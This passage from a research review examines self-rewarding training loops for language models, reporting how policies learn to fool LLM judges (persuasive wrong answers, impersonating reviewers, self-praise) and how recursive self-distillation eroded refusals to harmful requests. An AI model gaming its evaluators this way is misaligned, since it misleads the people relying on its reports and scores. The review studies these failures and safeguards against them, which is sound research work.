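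The claim about fading is also weaker than it looks, because the starting model's uncertainty stays in the bound. The term $B_T$, which contains $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But $c$ covers the starting model too, so $A$ is always at least $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$, and $A$ never shrinks.

The bound is also too weak to be useful for text of ordinary length. If each token of a 300-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and the bound is uninformative until a round contains tens of trillions of pairs. The proof assumes that response length is fixed, so it does not cover the failure that He and colleagues saw when they rewarded the probability of the whole response and the answers became too short.

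The paper cites earlier experiments, where gains came early and then levelled off, as consistent with its theory. But a shrinking contrast between preferred and rejected responses would produce the same pattern. The proof is compatible with the collapse experiments. In both, the model becomes more consistent with itself, and whether that helps depends on which answers it favored at the start.

### Traits that grow, hold or fade

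Tone, optimism and political leaning have no correct answers, so accuracy can't measure changes in them. Researchers instead give a model a trait, train it on its own outputs, and measure the trait after each cycle.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did this with seven traits, including flattery, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. (An idempotent operation changes nothing further when repeated.) GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model trained to have it.

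In most experiments, each cycle started again from the original model and fine-tuned it on the previous model's outputs. The traits usually held steady or faded. Bliss, for example, lasted for 20 cycles without growing. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but fell almost to zero when it had learned from 26. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random seeds, the trait did not grow in any of them. A separate set of 270 runs, in which the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat replies, produced 12 cases of amplification.

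With DPO, by contrast, traits grew across a wide range of settings, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights. Each cycle used the latest model's response as the winner and the original model's response as the loser. The text stayed mostly coherent, although the sentences became very short. When each cycle started from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

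Continual DPO is the closest of these designs to a self-rewarding loop, but it has no judge. Roe and colleagues marked the newer response as better every time, to imitate users who always prefer the latest model. Their experiment shows what a consistent preference for a trait can do over many cycles, but not whether a model judging its own responses has such a preference.

Some self-training methods resemble this design. Temporal Self-Rewarding often pairs a response from the current model with one from the starting model, and it carries the current model's weights into the next round. SynPO also takes its rejected responses from the starting model, but it restarts training from that model each round, much like the version in which traits stopped growing. If these results also hold for those methods, Temporal Self-Rewarding would be more likely than SynPO to magnify a habit that separates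 new responses from old ones. This is a guess, because the experiments with those methods measured quality, not traits.

Length is the habit with the best evidence from real self-judging. Responses more than doubled in length over two rounds of Self-Rewarding. Roe and colleagues also describe a 2024 theory by Ren and colleagues that repeated training always amplifies a model's initial bias. Ren and colleagues tested it with on-policy DPO and a length bias. Traits that faded under plain fine-tuning contradict any broad reading of the theory, though not necessarily the theory under its own assumptions.

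The evidence on opinions is thinner. A 2025 study found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became more politically biased when it trained repeatedly on political articles it had written. The same year, Qiu and colleagues proposed the lock-in hypothesis, in which a model influences what its users believe, the users write text that reflects those beliefs, and later models learn from that text. They support it with past changes between model versions and a simulation. Both the study and the hypothesis concern written text that returns as training data, and neither involves a model grading its own pairs.

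### Safety behaviour

The loop can also produce a trait that the starting model didn't show. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models to imitate themselves. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a request and a short extra phrase. Another copy, the student, receives only the request, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. The updated student then becomes the next teacher.

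The researchers used 20 harmful requests, all of which the models at first refused or answered safely. The extra phrase was harmless, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and adding it to a prompt did not by itself make the original models more willing to help with harmful requests. After repeated training with "Excellent", Qwen3 14B complied with 97 percent of a separate set of harmful requests, up from 31 percent, and Phi-4 14B complied with 94 percent, up from 26 percent. The phrase "Do not help with my request" caused no such rise.

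These figures come from runs in which the teacher wrote the training text. When the student wrote it, compliance rose less, to between 47 and 57 percent with "Excellent". The effect also grew with model size across the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the phrase slightly shifts the first few tokens of a reply, which strongly influence whether a model refuses, and that each round adds to the shift. Changing the opening words of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", is enough to turn it into an answer. Checking the first round's data would not have revealed the problem, since every response in it was safe.

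The result is closer to a worst case than to a typical one. The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest scores for unsafe behaviour, after excluding models that had begun to write nonsense. Randomly generated harmless requests did not make the model less safe, but harmless requests did when the researchers used an already unsafe model to search for ones likely to have that effect. The method also matches token probabilities instead of using preference pairs, so it had no judge, and one that favoured refusals might have stopped the drift.

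*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined under Absolute Zero, a method in which a coding model invents problems and learns from solving them. The reward is hard to game because it comes from running the code, but it measures only whether the program works. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder behaved safely in 63.5 percent of tests. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on the problems and solutions it had generated, the figure was 52.25 percent. They doubt that harmful content in the data caused the decline. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so repeating the loop may not be the cause either.

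The loop can make a model safer when the judge grades safety. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it did so for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but the same method made Llama 3.2 3B much less safe.

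## Can a model learn to satisfy its own judge without improving?

A judge that reads a finished answer can usually tell whether it looks right, meaning that the steps seem to follow, the format fits and the tone is confident. Confirming that the answer is correct often requires solving the problem. Answers that look right tend to be correct, so appearance is a reasonable guide when no model is being trained on the judge's verdicts. But a policy that is trained on them earns the same reward for making a wrong answer look right as for getting the answer right.

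In July 2026, Zhou measured how far the two can separate in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

### A loop with a hidden answer key

Zhou used GSM8K, where every answer is a number that a program can check. The main policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each iteration went as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model scores each answer for correctness from 0 to 1, without the answer key. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
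3. An accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same question become a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

A program then checked the policy's answers on 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key. Neither the policy nor the judge ever saw the key, and it did not affect the labels.

Averaged over three runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent over two iterations of training, while the share that were correct stayed near 20 percent. The judge's scores alone would have made the training look successful.

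### Why the policy was so often wrong

With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B can solve 93 percent of GSM8K questions, which leaves few wrong answers for a judge to accept. Zhou therefore turned reasoning off in the main experiment and required a short, structured reply containing a final answer and a brief trace. Turning reasoning off imitates a policy working at the limit of its ability, where Zhou expects the problem to arise.

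This limits what we can conclude from the flat accuracy. A policy that isn't allowed to work through a problem is unlikely to get better at solving it, whatever labels it trains on. The short replies may also have given the judge less to check. The experiment shows that acceptance can rise a long way without any gain in accuracy, but we can't use the size of the rise to predict how large it would be in models that reason normally.

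### How large the gap can get

The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from simple accounting. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The overall acceptance rate is

$$P = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap:

$$P - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

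The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals the share of wrong answers.

In Zhou's main result, the gap after training is 0.94 − 0.20 = 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.80. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 0.74/0.80, or 92.5 percent, of the wrong ones. Zhou reports a difference of only 0.06 between the acceptance rates for correct answers ($t$) and wrong answers ($f$). That puts $t$ at about 0.99 and $f$ at about 0.93, so by then the judge's verdict gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

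Larger models did not escape. The table shows results after training on a somewhat easier set of 128 test questions, averaged over three runs.

| Qwen3 model | Accepted | Correct | Gap in points | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 79.4% | 15.9% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4B | 90.9% | 29.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| 8B | 95.1% | 33.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| 14B | 92.2% | 39.1% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The bound also explains why settings with high accuracy show little or no gap. If the policy is right 93 percent of the time, the gap can't exceed 7 points, however lenient the judge is.

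A bad judge can still have a small gap. A judge that accepted every answer from that policy would have a gap of 7 points and would be useless for making preference pairs. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can also cancel out. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts 60 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 50 percent overall, so the gap is zero even though 40 percent of its verdicts are wrong.

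### Is the judge responsible?

To find out whether DPO itself caused the inflation, Zhou ran a control that rewarded answers for matching the answer key exactly, not for winning the judge's approval. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and Zhou concludes that the inflation is specific to training against the judge. But such a small gain from perfect labels suggests that the policy had little room to improve in this setup, so training against the judge explains the rise in acceptance better than the lack of progress.

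A later experiment shows more clearly that a judge can accept more answers without the model becoming more accurate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 policies to write worked solutions to GSM8K problems, against separate, frozen judges. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. The share of solutions the judge accepted rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 68 percent to nearly 100 percent while its accuracy fell from 33 to 9 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 percent and accuracy did not change.

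When Wang replaced the judge with the answer key, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. This policy could therefore have improved, but training on the judge's verdicts did not improve it. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key.

One of the accepted answers contained an ordinary addition error. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly calculated 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this answer a score of 0.82.

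Stronger policies can improve before they start to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with reasoning enabled, and used a weaker frozen model as the judge. Accuracy rose from just under 67 percent to about 73 percent, then fell while the reward kept climbing. Less than a third of the way through the run, about 90 percent of the policy's answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another reviewer. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar late collapse in accuracy.

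The same project also tested a judge that saw two solutions at once, as in OSP and PSO. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than one that scored single solutions, because the comparisons depended on qualities other than correctness. Comparing two answers therefore doesn't protect a self-judge from exploitation and may make the problem worse.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

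After the loop, two other judges also accepted a larger share of the policy's wrong answers, which suggests that the policy had not learned only the quirks of its own judge. Zhou tested this by giving the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to other judges, without any further training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers before the loop and 57 percent after it. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76 percent before and 92 percent after. Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the policy, accepted 77 percent of the wrong answers after the loop.

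Transfer can be weaker than this. Wang found that errors learned against the 1.5-billion-parameter judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while errors learned against the larger Qwen judges fooled it some of the time. A policy trained against a very weak judge may learn to exploit weaknesses that other judges don't share.

Zhou then combined Qwen, Llama and Gemma into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three models did. In the first run, the panel still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama alone. The average over three runs was 65 percent.

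Shared errors explain part of the failure. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel in the first run would have accepted 47 percent. That is still very high, so most of the failure comes from how lenient each judge had become toward these answers. For example, if three independent judges each accept a wrong answer half of the time, all three accept it 12.5 percent of the time. If a more convincing style raises each judge's rate to 90 percent, that rises to 73 percent. Zhou proves more generally that a feature that pushes every judge toward acceptance also pushes any panel toward acceptance, provided that an extra vote in favour never causes a rejection.

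Training against the panel did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41 to 73 percent. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers, rising from 56 to 85 percent.

Panels of stronger models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. Cleverer ways of weighting their votes recovered at most 11 percent of the lost accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from different companies made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

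### A second model, with mixed results

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, in five runs that differed only in random seed. In three of them, acceptance rose from 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent, while accuracy stayed near 24 percent. The false-positive rate rose from 54 percent to between 75 and 82 percent. In the other two runs, acceptance fell slightly and the false-positive rate did not rise.

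The loop therefore doesn't always lead to this failure, even with the same model, data and settings. Three of the five runs were affected, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Because the same setup can produce both outcomes, one clean run is weak evidence that a method is safe.

Answers in the affected runs also became much longer. The share that hit the length limit rose from about 14 percent before training to between 40 and 44 percent afterward. The errors transferred again, as Qwen3-4B accepted more of the wrong answers from the affected runs it checked.

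### Making the judge answer first

The simplest remedy would be to tell the judge to check its work. Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem independently and to reject any answer it was unsure about, but the judge could still see the policy's answer. It still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers.

Changing the order of the steps worked far better. The judge had to write down its own answer before using the policy's, and it accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. On the same set of 128 questions, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent. The policy's answer was visible throughout, so the improvement came from making the judge commit to its own answer first. Hiding the policy's answer completely gave much the same result on the full test set, where the judge also accepted 97 percent of the correct answers.

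With this rule, a wrong answer gets through only if the judge makes the same mistake. So the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's own error rate:

$$f \;\le\; 1 - s$$

Here $s$ is the share of problems that the judge solves correctly. With $s = 0.93$, the limit is 7 percent. The measured rate was lower because a judge that gets a problem wrong won't always give the same wrong answer as the policy. Strictly, the limit holds only if $s$ is measured on the problems that the policy got wrong and the judge's answers don't depend on what the policy wrote.

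Zhou also based the training reward on the judge's independent answers. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate rose from 65 to 89 percent. This change prevented false rewards, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

With the Gemma policy, a Qwen3-4B judge that solved each problem itself prevented inflation in all three runs. However, Zhou let this judge reason and use up to 2,048 tokens per problem, compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

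### The judge has to know the answer

Zhou's main experiment suits this repair unusually well because the judge could solve 93 percent of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning off, solved about 20 percent. In an ordinary self-training loop, the policy and the judge tend to make the same mistakes. A judge that answers first would then reward the policy for repeating the model's usual answer, which is a form of sharpening.

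In Zhou's programming experiment, selection by a judge that was too weak raised the judge's acceptance rate much more than it improved the programs. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected the one it rated highest. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own work, selection raised the share of programs that passed hidden tests only from 27 to 29 percent, while the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that share widened from 20 to 59 points. Having the judge solve each problem before grading narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it to 64 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

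Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs in batches, and the best-scoring ones became the starting point for the next batch. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored well but failed hidden tests.

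| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge answers first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the ordinary judge gave full marks to a program that merged the intervals 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, although they don't touch. It cited the faulty line as a reason for the high score. On the second task, the judge's own solution was wrong, and in one run the programs settled at exactly the same level of correctness as that solution.

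The judge's size was a poor guide to its reliability. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in one of three. With Haiku as an ordinary judge, only 4 of 96 programs received high scores but failed. These results come from small tasks and few runs. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

This fix is also uncommon in practice. Gozel examined 24 standard judging setups from eight widely used evaluation frameworks, and none required the judge to answer first. Nine included instructions for the judge to work through the problem with the answer already in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's test.

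### When there is no answer to match

Comparing two numbers is easy, but most preference training concerns explanations, advice and other writing with no single correct answer. A judge could write its own letter of condolence before reading the policy's, but two good letters may have almost nothing in common. Rejecting every letter that differs from the judge's would be useless, and asking whether the letters are equally good requires the judgment that the rule was meant to replace. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to criteria or runnable tests, but leaves this to future work.

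Developers can't avoid using judges for writing or open-ended research, because no program can score the quality of that work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton make this point in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They report that in every setup they tried, a single policy trained directly on a judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge.

Giving the judge a reference answer helped in *References Improve LLM Alignment*, but that answer came from a stronger model. A reference answer can also make a judge too strict. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), supplying the solution resolved 85 percent of the cases in which judges gave too much credit, but cases of too little credit rose from 9 to 12. A judge's own beliefs can also make it too strict. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without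 the source text flagged 54 percent of correct answers as faulty when it saw the question, and 20 percent when it saw only the answer. The paper attributes this to the judge forming its own idea of the answer from the question and marking down anything different.

Without an answer key, it is also harder to tell whether training has improved a model or only made it more persuasive. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) studied this indirectly in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They had a small Gemma 4 model write arguments about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels, judge the arguments in pairs and train on its own verdicts. They then tested the model's moral judgment on other material.

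The model became more decisive, but its judgment did not improve. It used "must" and "should" more often, which its judge rewarded, and on difficult dilemmas it changed its verdict half as often when the researchers reversed the order of the options. It still sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44 percent of the time, compared with 45), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. That drop is small, and fables are a narrow test of moral judgment.

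Chat benchmarks can miss this kind of failure because they rely on judges too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies could learn outputs that earned undeservedly high scores from both the training judge and stronger judges, including the one that grades Arena-Hard. Those policies trained for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, with the training judge scoring new outputs throughout. PSO and SAO train on fixed datasets, which give a policy less opportunity to find such outputs, but a higher Arena-Hard score can't rule them out.

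## Which safeguards keep the loop stable?

Some safeguards check the model's verdicts against one another, using only the model and its earlier versions. Others add information the model did not produce, such as a known answer or the result of running a program. Comparing verdicts can expose random errors, because these rarely repeat, but it can't expose a mistake the model makes every time.

### Agreement with the previous round

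When two responses are about equally good, a small change to the model can reverse its preference between them. A ranking that survives a round of training is therefore more likely to reflect a real difference in quality. Wang and colleagues built CREAM on this idea. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt and ranks them by implicit reward.
2. The previous round's model ranks the same five responses.
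3. For each prompt, the method counts how many of the ten possible pairs both models put in the same order. This share is a rescaled form of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.
4. It averages the shares over all prompts to get an agreement rate, $C$.
5. The current model trains on its highest- and lowest-ranked responses to each prompt, with $C$ as the soft label.

The loss is

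$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CREAM}} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

This is OSP's soft-label loss with $C$ in place of the preference strength, so $C$ sets the gap at which training stops.

Suppose the current model ranks five responses, from best to worst, as V, W, X, Y, Z, so V and Z form the training pair. The table shows two possible rankings by the previous model, with β = 0.1, the value Wang and colleagues used.

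| Previous model's ranking | Pairs in the same order | Soft label from this prompt alone | Gap at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, V, X, Z, Y | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 13.9 nats |
| Z, V, W, X, Y | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 4.1 nats |

In the second row the two models disagree about the training pair itself, and the lower label limits what the policy learns from it. But CREAM averages agreement over all prompts, so every pair in a round gets the same label. If half of the prompts resembled the first row and half the second, the pairs in both rows would get a label of 0.7 and stop at 8.5 nats. The CREAM paper presents the method as a way to learn less from disputed pairs, but the published algorithm learns less from every pair when a round has many disputed pairs.

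The method kept Llama 3 stable for much longer than ordinary self-rewarding did. The table gives average accuracy on the five question sets described earlier.

| Round | Self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

With Llama 2, CREAM prevented most of the damage from ordinary self-rewarding but improved the model little. After two rounds, accuracy was 50.5 percent with CREAM, about a point above its starting level, compared with 40.1 percent with ordinary self-rewarding and 59.4 percent with outside labels.

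Much of the protection may come simply from softer labels. Wang and colleagues also tried a fixed label, chosen by testing values between 0.1 and 0.9. After two rounds, Llama 2 scored 50.0 percent with the fixed label, almost as high as with CREAM. Llama 3 scored 81.3 percent, about 2 points lower than with CREAM. Constant smoothing had done worse than DPO in the margin-matching experiment, where the labels came from GPT-4, so it may help mainly when the labels are poor.

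Wang and colleagues report the first agreement rate as 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another. They describe 0.39 as acceptable, but any label below 0.5 trains the policy toward the response that its judge ranked lower. With β = 0.1, a label of 0.39 sets a target gap of 4.5 nats in favor of that response. The lower figure may come from the first round, when the previous model is also the reference model and so has no implicit reward. CREAM instead ranks that model's responses by their log-probability, which measures something different.

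### Agreement between two ways of judging

A model trained with DPO can judge a pair of responses by answering a judging prompt or through its implicit reward. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared the two methods during ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral 7B. The methods disagreed on 48 to 52 percent of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance.

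The researchers' method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), uses this disagreement in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCIR}} = \mathbb{1}[\text{both judges pick the same winner}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The first term trains the policy only on pairs where the two judges agree. The second applies when at least one judge gives its choice a probability above 0.7, and trains the other judge to match it. It also rewards confident predictions, since otherwise both judges could agree by giving every pair a probability of 0.5. The two terms have equal weight because $\alpha$ is set to 1.

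The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral 7B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on examples of answering and judging. The outside judge was Skywork, a reward model trained on other preference data.

| Round | Self-rewarding | Outside reward model | SCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 10.7% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
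| 3 | 10.7% | 15.9% | 24.9% |

Agreement explains only part of this lead. SCIR's prompted judge chooses between two responses, while the self-rewarding baseline scores each one out of five, and this difference accounted for most of PSO's gain. SCIR also averages four versions of the judging prompt and penalizes length. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round, the model still reached 22.7 percent without the consistency loss and 22.4 percent without the filter for agreed pairs.

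On RewardBench, the two judges were more accurate on pairs where they agreed than either judge was alone, so agreement is some evidence of correctness. But training the judges to agree makes their later agreement weaker evidence, because one judge may have learned the other's mistakes. The model's chat scores rose, but its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, stayed between 36 and 37 percent throughout.

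### Errors that both judges share

Suppose a filter keeps only the pairs on which two judges agree, and each judge picks the better response in 80 of 100 pairs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68 pairs and be right on 64 of those, or 94 percent. If they shared 15 of their 20 errors, they would agree on 90 pairs and be right on 75 of those, or only 83 percent. In that case, the filter would remove the ten pairs on which one judge was wrong and keep all 15 on which both were wrong.

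CREAM and SCIR both compare closely related judges, which probably share many of the same errors. If the current and previous models both prefer answers saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, CREAM will train more strongly on that preference because they agree. Both methods can therefore make the loop more stable without correcting the model's existing errors.

Wang and colleagues tested a less closely related judge by having CREAM compare the current model's rankings with those of the outside reward model, which also drew on answer keys. After one round, Llama 2's average accuracy was 50.2 percent with the outside rankings and 48.8 percent with rankings from its own earlier version. Llama 3 scored about the same either way. The outside rankings only set the strength of the labels, and the model's own judge still chose the winners.

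### Stopping early

If performance improves before it declines, the loop can be stopped in time, but the best stopping point varies from run to run. These results come from CREAM, SCIR and DICE, Chen and colleagues' method based on implicit rewards.

| Run | Measure | Best result | Last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, Llama 3 | Accuracy | 81.0% in round 1 | 68.6% in round 5 |
| CREAM, Llama 3 | Accuracy | 83.7% in round 3 | 82.7% in round 5 |
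| Self-rewarding, Mistral 7B Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 26.7% in round 1 | 24.0% in round 3 |
| DICE, Zephyr 7B | Length-controlled win rate | 20.7% in round 2 | 14.0% in round 3 |
| DICE, Llama 3 | Length-controlled win rate | 27.6% in round 2 | 20.6% in round 3 |

Chen and colleagues suspect that part of DICE's third-round drop came from reusing the same prompts in every round. If so, using new prompts each round might delay the decline.

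The best rounds in the table were all identified using answer keys or GPT-4's grades. Developers could stop after a fixed number of rounds without outside evidence, but a two-round limit would have stopped CREAM too soon and ordinary self-rewarding too late. Stopping also limits the damage but doesn't repair the judge, so restarting the loop would bring back the same problem.

### Replaying older preferences

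DICE mixes pairs from the original preference data into each round of self-made ones. This is called experience replay, and its purpose is to keep the model from forgetting what the original labels taught it. If $\gamma$ is the share of original pairs, the training data are

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{round}} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{self-made}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{original}}$$

Each round used 9,600 pairs. The best share of replayed original pairs was 0.5 for Zephyr (about 4,800 pairs) and 0.1 for Llama 3 (about 960). The replayed pairs come from UltraFeedback, so their labels come from GPT-4.

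Replay helped most when the self-made labels had an obvious flaw. In Zephyr's first round, without a correction for length, replay raised the length-controlled win rate from 13.3 to 15.9 percent. The length correction alone raised it more, to 18.9 percent, and adding replay to the correction brought it to 19.0 percent.

Training too much on the original pairs can also do harm. Zephyr's win rate fell below 5 percent after two rounds of training on those pairs alone, though Llama 3's rose slightly. Replay also didn't prevent DICE's third-round decline, likely because the old pairs contain responses from other models. These pairs reinforce earlier preferences but don't show whether the policy's newest responses are good, so replay can't correct a flaw that appears only during the loop.

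### A few known answers

New answers can test the policy's current behavior, and even a small number may be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME) tested this by having Qwen3-4B-Base solve GSM8K problems and then judge its own solutions. The reward was the log probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. For each problem, the model wrote six solutions, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

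At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy rose from roughly 30 percent to more than 90 percent, and freezing the judge made little difference. But when training continued well past this point, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then tried two remedies:

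- A panel of four judges, made up of the policy and frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models, gave a smoother reward, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.
- Known answers prevented the collapse. For a random share of training problems, the judge saw the correct answer before giving its verdict. With a share of 10 percent, accuracy stayed stable. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly.

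GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 1 percent is only about 75 answers. One possible reason for such a large effect is that the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability of "Yes". Suppose that probability is always 0.95 for a correct solution. For a wrong but persuasive one, it is 0.99 when the judge doesn't have the answer and 0.0001 when it does. The persuasive solution then scores 0.04 higher than the correct one on most problems, but about 9.2 lower on problems with known answers. With 1 percent known answers, it scores 0.05 lower on average. If the reward were the probability itself, it would still score 0.03 higher.

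If this explanation is right, the result would be hard to transfer to DPO. DPO limits how much any single pair can affect an update, so a few correct labels can't outweigh many wrong ones in the same way. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of problem, on which the judge could easily compare a solution with the known answer.

Training can also combine known answers with the model's own judgment of a quality that those answers don't measure. In another experiment, the researchers trained two versions of the same model on questions about short texts. One was rewarded only for exactly matching the correct answers. The other was also rewarded for answers that it judged the text to support, whether or not they seemed true. The second version scored higher on a separate test in which the text contradicts common knowledge (70.4 percent versus 61.8 percent). But it was less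 accurate on held-out questions from the training datasets (57.0 percent versus 62.1 percent), and its accuracy on one of those datasets fell by half.

### Program tests and proof checkers

Developers can replace some of the judge's verdicts on code with tests. A program that passes and one that fails form a preference pair, and a hard label is reasonable because the test result doesn't depend on a judge's confidence. A proof checker does the same for mathematics written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, however persuasive the proof looks.

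Tests and proof checkers don't inherit the model's errors, but they check only what someone has specified. Tests can miss cases, and a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what the user intended. If the model writes its own tests, the same misinterpretation of the task can appear in both the program and the tests, so running them would catch coding slips but not the misinterpretation. A judge that answers the question itself before grading can likewise repeat the misinterpretation in its own answer.

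A verifier also checks only what its specification covers, which did not include safety for the coding model trained with Absolute Zero. Developers who test one part of a model's behaviour still need other evidence about the rest.

### Outside checks in a large model

Alibaba's Qwen Team encountered this problem while training a much larger model, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). The model has versions with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters and simulates the environments in which AI agents work. For example, it predicts what a computer terminal would display after an agent's command.

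During reinforcement learning, a language model scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the average was multiplied by five to give a reward of up to 25. The policy learned to raise its scores by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and by repeating important terms from the judge's instructions. The report does not identify the judge as the policy itself, so this is evidence about training against a language-model judge in general.

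The team responded with three changes:

1. A program checked some predictions and gave a reward of 0 or 25. The team combined the judge's rewards with the program's at a ratio of nine to one.
2. The judge's instructions separated content that has one correct form from content that can vary. Content with one correct form had to match exactly, so praise there earned nothing.
3. Software extracted the final prediction from the model's output, so the judge never saw the model's reasoning or any praise it contained.

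The program's share of the reward is small. If nine to one means the weight of each score, failing the program's check lowers the reward by at most 2.5 points, while raising the judge's average rating from 3 to 4 adds 4.5. Self-praise that raised the judge's rating could therefore increase the total reward even when the prediction failed the program's check, which makes the other two changes important.

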